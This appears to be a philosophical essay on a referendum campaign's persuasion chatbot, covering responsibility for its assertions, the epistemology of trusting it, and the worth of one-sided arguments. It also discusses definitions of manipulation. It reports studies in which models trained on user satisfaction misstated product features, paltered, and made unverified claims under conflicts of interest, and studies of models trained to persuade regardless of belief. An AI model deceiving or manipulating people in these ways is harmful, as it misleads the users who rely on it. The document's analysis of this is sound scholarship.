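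If the figure was on the campaign's page of facts, the chatbot was close to reading a script, and it is fair to say that the campaign told the resident that traffic fell by a fifth. If the chatbot generated the figure in answer to her question, nobody at the campaign had seen it. The campaign might still count as having asserted the figure if it had promised in advance to stand behind whatever the chatbot wrote. Without such a promise, it might be to blame for the false figure without having asserted it.

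An assertion commits a particular speaker to a particular listener, who is then entitled to rely on it. In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr (2025) argues that treating chatbots as proxies doesn't account for this commitment, and that it seems most natural to attribute the responsibility to the chatbot itself. So either chatbots don't really speak, and people are fundamentally mistaken about their output, or the concept of responsibility has to be broadened.

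The gap looks real for a general-purpose assistant. It looks easier to close for a campaign, which can accept responsibility by announcing that it stands by its chatbot's messages, or be held responsible by law. The resident needs someone who can correct the figure and who will lose something by getting it wrong, and a campaign can meet both conditions. The chatbot can offer her only words. If she catches it in an error, it may well write that it is sorry, but Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025), in *Chatbot apologies*, argue that a chatbot can give only a rote apology because it lacks the capacities that a real one requires.

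### Whether beliefs from chatbots are a new kind

If the resident accepts the figure, her belief doesn't fit neatly into the usual categories. Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, contrasts beliefs that people get from instruments with beliefs they get from testimony. Theories of instruments suit a fuel gauge, whose needle is causally connected to the level in the tank. They cover the reliability of the gauge and the driver's eyesight, but include little about sentences. Theories of testimony cover sentences, but most assume a human speaker who has intentions, bears responsibility and can be an object of trust. According to Freiman, even Lackey reserves testimony for persons. Freiman therefore proposes a category of *technology-based beliefs*, which come from a non-human source in ordinary language.

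Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, replies that Freiman's account is only a rough sketch because it doesn't explain when a technology-based belief would be justified. The resident could use it to classify her belief but not to decide whether to hold it. Iizuka prefers to ask how the listener treats the output. Someone who reads "p" and comes to believe *p* takes the output at face value and treats its source as a testifier, while someone who infers something else from "p" treats the source as an instrument.

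If a clock always runs ten minutes fast, its owner can still tell the time from it. To be useful in this way, an instrument has to be *stable*, meaning that its output varies with the world in a way its user understands. Similarly, when Iizuka used ChatGPT to translate philosophy into Japanese, it often rendered the technical term "defeat" with an ordinary word for losing, or with one for losing a lawsuit. The mistake was easy to correct once Iizuka had recognised the pattern.

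The resident could read the chatbot's figures the same way. If she knew that it always gave the most favourable estimate in circulation, she might read "a fifth" as "somewhere between a twentieth and a fifth". Discounting a canvasser's remarks like this might insult him, but Iizuka sees no such problem with a chatbot. However, the resident doesn't know whether or how this chatbot slants its figures. Many users can compare notes about ChatGPT, but this chatbot runs on instructions she can't see, and its users have little time to compare notes because the campaign ends next week.

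Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, also doubts that new concepts of this kind help much with practical questions, such as which of several AI systems to rely on. Bell recommends modelling an AI system *as if* it were a human testifier, without claiming that it is one, much as scientists use analogies. Where the analogy holds, it is useful because the resident can ask about the chatbot's track record, its employer's interests, and whether other sources agree with it. The analogy is more dangerous where she would have trusted a human speaker because he was sincere, since she then has to find out what, if anything, takes the place of sincerity.

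### How far the figure should move her

In *Chatbot Epistemology*, Schneider (2024) argues that beliefs are not justified when they rest on what chatbots say. Philosophers disagree about whether justification requires a reliable source or reasons that the believer can state, and Schneider thinks chatbots provide neither. They are unreliable because they make things up, repeat biases and tend to agree with their users. Ordinary users also can't tell how a chatbot produced an answer, where its supposed reasons came from or whether someone has tampered with it, and they don't know how to trace a mistake. Experts might vouch for a system, but developers often keep the details secret, and even a good assessment applies only to the version the experts examined, because an update changes the system.

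Schneider was writing about the models of 2024, and parts of the case would also apply to human experts. A patient can't explain how her doctor's brain arrives at a diagnosis, but she is not usually wrong to accept it. A list of typical failures also doesn't establish how reliable a system is about traffic statistics in particular. The point about updates is harder to answer, because the campaign could rewrite the chatbot's instructions overnight, and last week's check would then be little evidence of how reliable it is now.

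Instead of deciding whether the chatbot is reliable or not, the resident can ask how much its statement should change her confidence. Let $p$ be the probability that she gave the claim before she heard it. Let $r$ be the probability that the source would state the claim if it were true, and $f$ the probability that the source would state it if it were false. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence,

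$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{stated}) = \frac{rp}{rp + f(1-p)}.$$

Suppose she starts at $p = 0.5$ and that $r = 0.8$. Of 100 such claims, 50 would be true, and the source would state 40 of those. If $f = 0.1$, it would also state 5 of the false ones, so 40 of the 45 stated claims would be true, and hearing one would raise her confidence to 0.89. If $f = 0.4$, it would state 20 of the false ones, and her confidence would rise only to 40/60, or 0.67. If $f$ were as high as $r$, the statement would leave her at 0.5. Surprising claims need a better source, because with $p = 0.1$, even the source with $f = 0.1$ would bring her only to 0.47.

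This formula has no term for the speaker's belief. In people, belief helps explain why $r$ is larger than $f$. An honest engineer who has read the traffic counts is more likely to believe that traffic fell by a fifth if it did than if it didn't, and she says what she believes. If she believes the claim 80% of the time when it is true and 10% of the time when it is false, and always says so, then $r = 0.8$ and $f = 0.1$. Stella could have the same $r$ and $f$ while believing none of what she taught, because the library books and her sense of duty connected her statements to the facts.

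A persuader without beliefs needs something else to make that connection. This could be training for correctness, a tool that looks figures up, a page of checked facts, or staff who read samples of the messages and fear a fine. Each makes the chatbot less likely to state a figure when it is false. A fluent style doesn't, because it makes true and false figures equally easy to produce. Researchers can estimate $r$ and $f$ by checking many of a model's claims, without first deciding whether it has beliefs.

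The resident's own judgement can also help. Iizuka describes a listener who accepts only those claims that seem right to her. If 60% of a chatbot's claims are true, and she correctly tells true from false 90% of the time, then

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.9}{0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.1} \approx 0.93,$$

so about 93% of the claims she accepts will be true. This is the same formula, with her acceptance in place of the source's statement. Iizuka doesn't claim that people really are this good at filtering a chatbot's output. People pick up signs of doubt or dishonesty from other people, and a chatbot may not give the same signs. For a figure about a city that she has never seen, the resident's filter may be no better than a coin toss, and then 60% of what she accepts will be true, exactly as if she had accepted everything.

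Her confidence in the figure then affects her confidence in the case for the charge. Suppose she would be 0.8 confident that the charge would speed up her own road if she were certain that traffic had fallen in the other city, and 0.2 confident if she were certain that it hadn't. Before she hears the figure, $p = 0.5$ and her confidence that the charge would speed up her road is also 0.5. That confidence should rise to $0.8 \times 0.89 + 0.2 \times 0.11$, or about 0.73, with the careful source and to 0.6 with the careless one, and it should reach 0.8 only if the source couldn't be wrong.

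Suppose her doubts about the other premises stay the same. The guaranteed minimum probability that the charge would leave the city better off then rises from 0.35 to 0.45 if the source is careless, and to 0.58 if it is careful. Only the careful source raises it above one half, and she cannot tell from the message's wording which source she has.

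## What an argument is worth when its source would argue either side

Suppose the resident checks every figure the chatbot gave her, including the one about the other city, and finds them all correct. She still knows that the same chatbot would have argued against the charge if the opposing campaign had used it, probably with equally accurate figures. That doesn't make anything she read less true, but it may make the claims together a weaker reason to vote yes.

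### What a stake in the argument does

One objection to such sources, which McKenna calls the Sophistry Argument, is that machines, unlike human persuaders, have no "skin in the game". A person who believes what she says is committed to its truth, and one who only pretends to believe it is committed to keeping up the pretence. A machine without mental states has neither commitment.

McKenna replies that a stake can also motivate people to lie. A canvasser who will lose his job if the vote fails has a motive to invent a figure, a motive that a chatbot with no interests lacks. But this is only a small advantage for the chatbot, because the campaign has the same motive and can give it false figures to repeat.

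Part of the trouble is that "stake" can mean two things. A speaker may gain if people believe her, which is a reason to distrust her, or she may lose if she is wrong, which is a reason to trust her. The campaign will gain if the resident believes the chatbot. If the chatbot is wrong, the campaign will lose something only if someone notices before the vote.

McKenna also remarks that someone who admits she doesn't believe her own case is unlikely to persuade anyone. Yet barristers come close to doing this every day. A judge knows that a barrister argues for whoever instructed her, but her arguments may still persuade him to decide for her client.

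### Barristers, devil's advocates and sophists

In England, the "cab-rank rule" generally obliges a barrister to take a case in her field if she is free, so the court can't infer her opinion of the case from her accepting it. Courts can accept this because another barrister argues the opposite case to the same judge and can question her witnesses. The profession can also punish a barrister who misleads the court. In a criminal trial, the prosecution must disclose material that might help the defence, which limits how much it can gain by leaving things out.

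For several centuries the Catholic Church appointed an official, popularly known as the devil's advocate, to argue against making a candidate a saint. He did this whatever he thought of the candidate. His argument made the discussion more balanced, because his listeners had already heard the case in favour and many of them probably wanted to accept it.

The sophists were teachers in ancient Greece who sold skill in argument. McKenna grants that their bad name may be unfair, but uses "sophist" to mean an "arguer for hire" who will argue for any conclusion without endorsing it, and for the opposite conclusion when the next customer wants it. In Athenian courts, a litigant could buy a speech from a professional writer and deliver it as his own. The jurors might not know who had written it, but they also heard the other party, who had his own time to speak, measured by a water clock.

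The campaign's chatbot is like a sophist hired to speak to the jurors one at a time, in their homes. The resident learns from the notice who is paying, which an Athenian juror did not know. But no opponent answers the chatbot, and the campaign has no duty to disclose the studies that count against the charge, so the resident has to think of the other side's arguments as well as judge the case.

### Indifference to truth

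McKenna suggests that such a source may trouble people because it is indifferent to truth, and draws on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit* (1986). For Frankfurt, a liar has to pay attention to the truth because she wants to hide it. A bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true, and it may well be. One of Frankfurt's examples is a Fourth of July orator who speaks at length about the country's divinely guided founders. The orator wants the crowd to think of him as a patriot and isn't trying to deceive them about history. In a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Frankfurt writes that the bullshitter necessarily tries to deceive us about "his enterprise", meaning what he is up to.

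Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, applied this idea to chatbots. They object to calling a chatbot's errors "hallucinations", because the word suggests a system that perceives the world and sometimes misperceives it. On their account, developers design language models to give the impression of representing the world accurately, and not actually to do so. They divide bullshit into two kinds:

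- *Soft bullshit* is speech or text produced without concern for its truth.
- *Hard bullshit* also involves an attempt to mislead the audience about what the speaker is doing.

"ChatGPT is bullshit" argues that chatbots produce at least soft bullshit. More tentatively, it suggests that they also produce hard bullshit, if their design is enough to give them intentions.

In *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, Fisher (2024) replies that language models can bullshit but need not. A model bullshits when it answers a factual question without assessing whether the answer is true, and suitable guardrails can prevent this. As with people, how much a model bullshits depends on how it is made. This seems right about the campaign's chatbot, which might look up every figure before sending it, or none.

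Another critique, *ChatGPT is not bullshit* in Times Higher Education, argues that the charge misunderstands both the technology and Frankfurt, whose project was a moral one. If bullshitting is a moral failing, presumably only those who could care about the truth can be guilty of it, and a chatbot that can't care about anything would not be. Hicks and colleagues can answer that by "soft bullshit" they are describing the text and blaming nobody, but the word then loses much of its force as a criticism.

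In its first message, the campaign's chatbot announces whose side it is on. It isn't hiding what it is trying to do, so its messages are difficult to classify as hard bullshit. That label would be easier to apply if the chatbot also claimed that it only wanted to help the resident make up her own mind.

A source can be indifferent to whether its conclusion is true or to whether its premises are. The barrister argues as if the truth of her conclusion didn't matter, and everyone in court knows this, but she isn't allowed to treat her facts that way. A chatbot that would argue for or against the charge could still be careful about traffic figures. Researchers have tried to measure whether models are that careful.

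### An index of indifference

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, compared what a model claims with what it seems to hold true. For each statement, they took the probability $p$ that the model gave it in a multiple-choice question, which they treat as its internal belief. They then recorded whether the model's answer to a user claimed that the statement was true ($y = 1$) or false ($y = 0$). Their Bullshit Index is

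$$\text{BI} = 1 - |r|, \qquad r = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_0}{\sigma}\sqrt{q(1-q)},$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the average values of $p$ for statements that the model claimed were true and false, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of $p$, and $q$ is the share of statements that it claimed were true. The number $r$ is the correlation between $p$ and $y$.

Suppose a model gives 50 statements a probability of 0.9 and another 50 a probability of 0.1. If it claims that 45 of the likely statements and 5 of the unlikely ones are true, $r$ is 0.8 and the index is 0.2. If it instead claims that 35 of the unlikely ones are true, $r$ falls to 0.25 and the index rises to 0.75. A model that always claimed that likely statements were false and unlikely ones were true would have an $r$ close to −1 and an index close to 0. The low index fits Frankfurt's view, since a consistent liar is not indifferent to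 the truth.

Liang and colleagues used the index to study *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a common kind of post-training that rewards a model for answers that people rate highly. They tested versions of two small Llama models before and after training that rewarded the user's immediate satisfaction. The models worked as shopping assistants. In one set of tests, a shopper wanted a particular feature, and the assistant's information about the cheapest product said that the product had it, said that the product lacked it, or didn't mention it. For Llama-3-8b, the share of answers claiming that the product had the feature changed as follows:

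| Assistant's information | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The index rose by 0.285. The models' multiple-choice answers suggested that what they told shoppers depended less on what they took to be true, though they had not become much more confused about the products.

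These models were small and old, and their training rewarded them for how satisfied a shopper was before finding out whether the claim was true. Other kinds of post-training reward correct answers, so the results don't show that post-training generally makes models indifferent to the truth. The results are more worrying for a chatbot that a campaign has trained to get voters to say yes at the end of a conversation, because that training would also reward an immediate reaction.

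Even without new training, assistants made more unverified claims when they had a conflict of interest. Liang and colleagues told them to serve both a user and an institution with its own interests, and such claims rose by about 26% for GPT-4o-mini and 27% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Another model identified these claims. Human raters often disagreed about what counted as bullshit, but when at least 80% of them agreed, the model's label matched theirs.

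An advocate's score on the index depends heavily on which statements researchers include. If a coin toss decides whether a chatbot argues for or against each proposal, its conclusions will be unrelated to any view it has, and it will score about 1 on them. The same chatbot could score close to 0 on the figures it cites, and a good barrister should have roughly the same two scores.

In the shopping tests, the most harmful technique after training was *paltering*, or using true statements to mislead. In one of Liang and colleagues' examples, an assistant mentions a fund's strong past returns but leaves out its high risks. Checking whether each sentence was true would not have protected shoppers from this. Training nearly doubled the harm that paltering did to their decisions and made it more harmful than unverified claims.

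### Three studies out of ten

The resident has the same problem if the chatbot cites only real studies. Suppose researchers have published ten independent studies of congestion charges, and each has a 0.7 probability of favouring the charges if they work and 0.3 if they don't. The chatbot accurately describes three of the studies, all of which favour the charge.

The *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. If the resident treats the three studies as a random sample, the ratio is

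$$\left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^3 \approx 12.7.$$

If she began with even odds, she would become 93% confident that the charge works.

But the chatbot didn't choose the studies at random. It always reports three favourable studies when there are three to report, so its message tells her only that at least three of the ten are favourable. If $X$ is the number of favourable studies, the ratio is

$$\frac{P(X \ge 3 \mid \text{works})}{P(X \ge 3 \mid \text{does not work})} = \frac{0.998}{0.617} \approx 1.6,$$

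which takes her from 50% to only 62%. Even if the charge doesn't work, the chatbot will usually find its three studies. And if those three were the only favourable ones, all ten together would count against the charge by a factor of about 30.

Other ways of learning about the same ten studies give very different ratios:

| What the resident learns | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| Three studies picked at random all favour the charge | 12.7 |
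| An advocate who reports three favourable studies whenever they exist has reported three | 1.6 |
| The same advocate could not find three | 0.004 |
| Advocates on both sides have each found three | 1 |
| Someone who has read all ten, and supports the charge only if at least six favour it, supports it | 18 |

A one-sided case is therefore some evidence that the charge works, because the advocate might have failed to make it, and failure would have been strong evidence against the charge. The resident can also set a harder test. If she asked for seven favourable studies instead of three and the chatbot supplied them, the ratio would be about 61, because seven would be very hard to find if the charge didn't work.

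Hearing from both sides helps less than one might expect. If each campaign's chatbot finds three studies that support its side, the resident learns only that between three and seven are favourable, which is equally likely whether or not the charge works. In court, an opponent is useful mainly because she can attack the other side's evidence and point out what it omits, but two chatbots that never see each other's messages do neither.

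The last row of the table shows what a speaker's belief can contribute. Someone who read all ten studies and supported the charge because most of them favoured it would give the resident strong evidence just by supporting it, even if she described none of them. The chatbot's side depended on who hired it, so the resident learns nothing about the charge from the fact that it argues in favour. The campaign's choice of side might be evidence if the campaign chose after reading the studies, but it might also have chosen that side because its donors run bus companies.

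People often choose sides for worse reasons than the evidence. If a sincere supporter formed her view for other reasons and then looked for three studies to back it up, her argument would be worth 1.6, the same as the chatbot's. Three studies picked at random by an indifferent source would be worth more. The resident loses something by listening to an indifferent persuader only if the believer she might have heard instead had based her belief on the evidence.

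### A judge who knows what the prosecutor wants

A listener who allows perfectly for selection can still be influenced. The economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow showed this in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) with the example of a prosecutor and a judge.

The prosecutor and the judge both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts when the probability of guilt is at least 0.5, while the prosecutor wants a conviction in every case. She chooses in advance what kind of investigation to run and must report the result truthfully. The judge would convict no one without an investigation, but a perfect investigation would lead him to convict the 30% who are guilty.

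The prosecutor does better with an investigation that always incriminates the guilty and also incriminates an innocent person with probability 3/7. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. Half of those 60 are guilty, so the probability of guilt after an incriminating result is

$$\frac{0.3}{0.3 + 0.7 \times \tfrac{3}{7}} = 0.5,$$

which is just enough for a conviction. The judge convicts 60% of defendants, twice as many as are guilty, although he knows exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation and reasons without error. He also gains nothing from it. He reaches the right verdict in 70 cases, the 30 guilty people and the 40 whom the investigation cleared, and he would have been right in 70 cases if he had acquitted everyone.

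The prosecutor can't get convictions in more than 60% of cases. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) gives the general constraint that, for a listener who follows Bayes' rule, the probabilities after hearing the result must average to the probability before it. Here, $0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.3$. If the prosecutor tried to get more convictions, the judge's probability of guilt would be below 0.5 in some of those cases, and he would acquit.

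The prosecutor's best investigation depends on what she wants, what the judge wants and the 30% chance of guilt they both start from, not on what she thinks of a particular defendant. An indifferent persuader could use the same investigation, and so could one without beliefs if someone had built it to maximise convictions.

Cheng and You did something similar with language models. They rewarded a sender model for moving another model's stance towards a target, whether or not the sender believed its message. Before any such training, the strongest sender they tested, DeepSeek-R1, moved the other model by an average of 0.23 points on a seven-point scale in a static setting with one round, and by 1.27 points in a dynamic one. With the training, a much smaller model became about as persuasive as large models. The listeners were also models, so the results don't measure how far people would move,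 although Cheng and You asked 45 people to check whether the changes looked reasonable.

A campaign could imitate the prosecutor by paying for a trial run of the charge and promising to publish the result. If it chose a test that an ineffective charge would often pass, a careful voter who started at 0.3 might be right to vote yes after a good result. But the judge in the example knows how the investigation works and that the prosecutor can't hide a result. The resident doesn't know how the chatbot selects what to tell her, and the campaign hasn't promised to tell her everything.

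### How indifferent the debaters were

The calculations so far assume that an indifferent persuader argues equally well for both sides. The experiment by Carro and colleagues partly tests this assumption. Four AI models, o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, debated both for and against stances they had stated consistently beforehand.

Each side in a debate had three turns of about 200 words. In some debates, both sides wrote their turns at the same time, and each pair of models debated again with the sides swapped. In others, the second debater could read the first one's latest argument before replying. Speaking second was a clear advantage in all but one of the six pairings. In another format, closer to the resident's conversation, one model argued alone and the judge asked it questions.

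Carro and colleagues rated the debaters with a version of the Elo system from chess, in which the predicted probability that debater 1 beats debater 2 is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_2 - E_1)/400}}.$$

In the simultaneous debates, o3 was rated 110.7 and Claude 12.9. That difference predicts that o3 would win 64% of its debates against Claude, and it won 61%.

All four models had higher ratings when they argued their own side. In the debates with turns, the gap was fairly small for o3 and Gemini and larger for the other two. Claude was rated almost level with o3 when each argued its own side, so nearly all of their overall difference of about 100 points came from debates in which they argued against their own stances. Models that argued alone also won more often on their own side, whether they had chosen that side or been assigned it.

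This doesn't show that belief made the arguments better. Some questions had an easy side. One asked whether a judge should take a large bribe to let a defendant go, and a debater arguing for the bribe would struggle whatever its stance. The debate judge's own leanings may also explain part of the gap, since it reached the same answer to a given question in about 85% of debates.

Conviction doesn't seem to have improved the writing either. The model that compared the arguments had no information about each debater's own stance, but it preferred the arguments against that stance and rated them as better supported by evidence. Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes effort and may lead to more elaborate arguments, as it does in people, but they doubt how far this applies to AI systems.

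If the debaters really were more persuasive when arguing their own side, a very persuasive argument is slight evidence that the model would have chosen that side by itself. The resident could hardly use this evidence, because she sees only one side's messages, and the best-written argument may be the one that goes against the model's own stance. Even if she could work out the model's stance, she would still need a reason to trust it on congestion charges.

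### Who chooses which side gets argued

One conversation with an arguer for hire might not matter much in a city where people hear many other arguments. McKenna's main worry is the whole supply, which McKenna calls the "marketplace of arguments". Nobody can think of every argument about a question like road pricing, so people rely on friends, newspapers, universities and think tanks to produce them. Ideally, these sources would provide a representative set, with the central arguments on every side and weaker ones in proportion. Real discussions often fall short, and people disagree about what would count as representative, since each side tends to think its own arguments are better.

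McKenna gives two reasons to expect AI to make the imbalance worse. First, until recently it took time and work to think of an argument, write it down and get it to readers. An AI system can produce enormous numbers of arguments within minutes, and the quantity may more than make up for any loss of quality. Second, only a few companies have the money, skills and computing power to build the most capable systems. Together, these two changes could let a handful of companies determine which arguments most people see. McKenna thinks this would be a problem even if the companies meant well, since they could be wrong about which conclusions are true.

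The second reason is weaker than the first. Building a leading model is very expensive, but a campaign can instead hire a vendor or download an open model, such as the Llama and Qwen models that Liang and colleagues tested. If both campaigns in the city can do this, the campaigns, rather than the model's developer, decide which side gets argued, unless the developer has trained the model to refuse one side. The campaign that can pay to message more voters gets its side argued more often.

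McKenna's worry fits general-purpose assistants better. If most people in the city ask one of a few assistants about the charge, and one of those assistants has a slight tendency to mention the case in favour first, it could affect far more voters than either campaign reaches. A resident couldn't detect this tendency from her own conversation, because an answer that leans towards the charge might reflect the evidence.

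When AI makes arguments easy to produce, the number of people making them also becomes weaker evidence. When making a case took effort, hearing many people argue for the charge was some evidence that the case had convinced many people. If 1,000 residents now receive the same three studies from one chatbot and repeat them to their neighbours, a voter may hear the case from ten apparently independent people. Their arguments all rest on the same three studies, and the number of people she hears from reflects how many messages the campaign could afford.

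## When influence by a system without intentions is manipulation

A chatbot that cites only the three favourable studies out of ten tells the resident nothing false, but she might well feel that the campaign had manipulated her if she later found out about the other seven. Many definitions of manipulation depend on what the manipulator intends. These definitions fit Shakespeare's Iago, who sets out to make Othello suspect his wife, but they fit the chatbot less well because it may not intend anything and the campaign may not know which tactics the chatbot uses. Klenk's *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) suggests that unintended manipulation could be a greater risk than people deliberately using AI to manipulate others.

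To compare definitions that might cover the chatbot, suppose a vendor trained it on thousands of practice conversations and rewarded it whenever a voter agreed to vote yes. Nobody at the vendor or the campaign chose its tactics. The resident reads the campaign's usual notice, and by the end she has decided to vote yes. The conversation might have gone in any of these ways:

- *Balanced*: the chatbot explains how the charge would free up the road. It also tells her that a cleaner would pay the same as a surgeon and that some drivers would divert through side streets. Everything it writes is true, and it leaves out nothing important. It has learned that some voters respond well to candour.
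- *Selective*: the campaign's page of facts lists ten studies, which together count against the charge. The chatbot accurately describes the three favourable ones and doesn't mention the rest. If she had known about all ten, she would have voted no.
- *Flattering*: the chatbot tells her that she has thought about this more carefully than almost anyone, and that 82% of people who think so carefully vote yes. It made up the figure.

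### Influence that the listener cannot see

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence, which affects people "in a way they aren't consciously aware of" and couldn't easily become aware of (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation*, 2018, revised March 2026). On this definition, manipulation threatens people's autonomy because they can't weigh or resist an influence they haven't noticed.

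On this definition, the balanced conversation is not manipulation, because the resident can see who is trying to persuade her and with what reasons. In the selective conversation, she knows that a campaign is arguing with her, but not what it has left out. She could ask about other studies, but the same chatbot would answer, so the influence is probably hidden enough to count as manipulation. The flattering conversation is a mixed case, because she may recognize the compliment as flattery without knowing that the figure is false.

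The short version of the definition doesn't require a mind, because it doesn't mention intentions. But *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) quotes a fuller version, in which the manipulator influences someone "intentionally and covertly" by exploiting weaknesses in how that person makes decisions. The people running the campaign could supply the intention if they had chosen the tactics, but here they chose only the goal.

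Plenty of manipulation is done openly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips as examples. Some philosophers reply that the manipulator only needs to hide the intention behind the influence, but a teenager who nags for a new phone hides neither the influence nor the intention. If the chatbot texted the resident every hour about how disappointed her neighbours would be, she would notice and still call it manipulation.

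The definition can also cover too much when applied to AI. As Carroll and colleagues point out, people may be unaware of how a system makes decisions, how its developers trained it, or even that it is there, and it is unclear which kind of ignorance matters. Nobody fully understands why a language model produces the words it does. If that were enough to make its influence hidden, the balanced conversation would be manipulation too.

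### Methods that do not aim to give reasons

Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, looks instead at why the manipulator uses a certain method. On this "indifference view", influence is manipulative when it serves a goal and the aim of revealing reasons to the target does not explain the method used. The influence must have a purpose, but that purpose can be a function rather than an intention. A website that makes a subscription hard to cancel has the function of keeping customers, whatever its designers intended. YouTube's "watch next" system picks videos that keep people watching, whether or not they have any reason to watch them.

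So manipulation doesn't require a mind, and all three conversations qualify. That is surprising for the balanced one, but Klenk accepts a similar example from the philosopher Moti Gorin, in which a politician gives voters good arguments only because she has worked out that good arguments are the best way to win. Klenk thinks she is still acting manipulatively, since she cares only about whether her tactics work. Similarly, the chatbot is candid with the resident only because candour won votes in training.

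This verdict is hard to accept from the resident's side, because she got the main considerations for and against, all of them true, and weighed them. It makes more sense as a judgement on the source, as does the contrast between a campaign that asks for accurate reasons and one that wants a yes by any means. A chatbot that is candid only because this persuades people will flatter the next voter if that works better on him.

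Klenk tentatively suggests testing for manipulation by comparing the method someone used with the method they would have chosen if they had been trying to reveal reasons. In the balanced conversation the two methods are the same, so the chatbot would not count as manipulative under the test, although it does under the definition. Klenk concedes that the view needs more work and says a key challenge is the risk of classifying too many generative AI systems as manipulative.

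The philosophers Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken, Matthew McKeever and Eliot Michaelson also hold that manipulation doesn't require intentions. *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), Cardiff University's summary of their view, describes a hypothetical engineer at Instagram who builds an algorithm to show people videos that interest them, and measures interest by viewing time. The algorithm learns to show far-right propaganda alongside advertisements for guns. Some viewers like the videos, and others find them repulsive but can't look away. The engineer never intended this, but it is tempting to say that something has manipulated the viewers.

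Pepp and colleagues reject the view that any influence that bypasses a person's rational decision-making is manipulation, whether or not anyone intended it. They point to cases like that of Daniel, who has been sober for three months after leaving a relationship built on heavy drinking. At dinner he sees a stranger who looks like his former partner, and he suddenly wants to get drunk. Seeing the stranger's face has bypassed his reasoning, but the stranger hasn't manipulated him.

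Pepp and colleagues therefore add the condition that the behaviour must exist partly *because* it tends to influence people in this way. The algorithm shows propaganda because propaganda keeps people watching longer than they would rationally have chosen, whereas the stranger's face doesn't look as it does because of its effect on Daniel. On this account the algorithm itself is the manipulator, and they conclude that companies should take precautions before they release such systems, whatever their engineers intend.

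This gives a better verdict than Klenk's on the balanced conversation, which influenced the resident through her reasoning. The flattering conversation is manipulation, because training kept the flattery for an effect that had nothing to do with reasons. The selective conversation is harder to classify, because it doesn't bypass the resident's reasoning. She reasons quite well, but from three unrepresentative studies that she takes to be typical.

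A looser sense of "bypass" might cover her case, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if the word includes every non-rational influence, it also covers graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for a job interview. The added condition also fails to exclude a baby's cry, which probably evolved partly because it gets adults to act before they think, though few people would call it manipulation.

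### Comparing her choice with a better-informed one

*Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (Tarsney, 2024) defines a statement as manipulative if it leads people away from the choices they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, in which they have seen all the available and relevant information and had enough time to think. A statement is deceptive if it leads them away from the beliefs they would endorse under those conditions. These definitions leave aside the source's motives and the listener's psychology, and Tarsney means them as a stricter standard than we usually apply to people.

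This test doesn't require the system to have a mind, and it correctly counts the selective conversation as manipulation, even though each sentence was true. The resident would have voted no if she had known about all ten studies, so the chatbot led her away from the choice she would have endorsed. The balanced conversation is not manipulation by this test, provided that she would still vote yes with more information and time.

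The test gives the wrong result for the flattering conversation. Suppose the charge is a good idea by her own standards, and she would have voted yes after a month of reading. Then the compliment and the false figure led her towards a choice she would have endorsed, so by this definition they did not manipulate her. The figure is still deceptive about how careful voters behave, and she would have good reason to resent the whole conversation even though she would have voted yes anyway.

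The test can also wrongly classify honest influence as manipulation. A canvasser who honestly passes on a study later proved wrong may lead someone away from the choice she would make if better informed, but "manipulative" seems the wrong word for him. The test is also hard to apply to politics, since people who know a great deal about road pricing, for example, still disagree about it.

In *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes* (2026), the philosopher Tom-Felix Berger objects to definitions of this kind, which mention only what a system does and not what it believes or wants. He argues that they fail to distinguish strategic deception, the sort that could lead to large-scale harm, from much simpler behaviour. He also argues that they give researchers little idea of what to look for inside a model.

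Berger proposes "g-beliefs" and "g-desires", meaning any internal states that guide behaviour in the way beliefs and desires do. By this definition, even a thermostat has very simple ones. A system strategically deceives someone if it causes her to believe something false, g-believes that it is false, g-desires that she believe it, and g-believes that its behaviour will make her believe it. These g-beliefs and g-desires must also produce the behaviour in the normal way.

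Suppose two chatbots give the resident the same false traffic figure. One takes it from an out-of-date page. The other has the right figure but sends the false one because that wins votes. Tarsney's test treats the two messages alike, which is reasonable from the resident's point of view, since they mislead her equally. An engineer needs to distinguish the chatbots, because correcting the page would fix the first, while the second might find another falsehood. Berger's objection is about deception, but it also applies to manipulation, since a definition that protects listeners may be a poor guide to which systems are dangerous. The definition based on g-belief does bring back the difficulty Tarsney wanted to avoid, because someone has to find out what the chatbot g-believes.

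### Four criteria for AI systems

Carroll and colleagues describe four features that a definition of manipulation might include, but don't settle on one definition. For each feature, they explain how researchers could look for it and what would go wrong.

- *Incentive*: a system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases its reward in training. The chatbot has one, since its reward was a yes. But a system may never act on its incentives.
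- *Intent*: a system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. Carroll and colleagues stress that they are not attributing a mind to the system or excusing its designers.
- *Covertness*: the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her.
- *Harm*: on one definition, an action harms someone if she would have been better off on balance without it.

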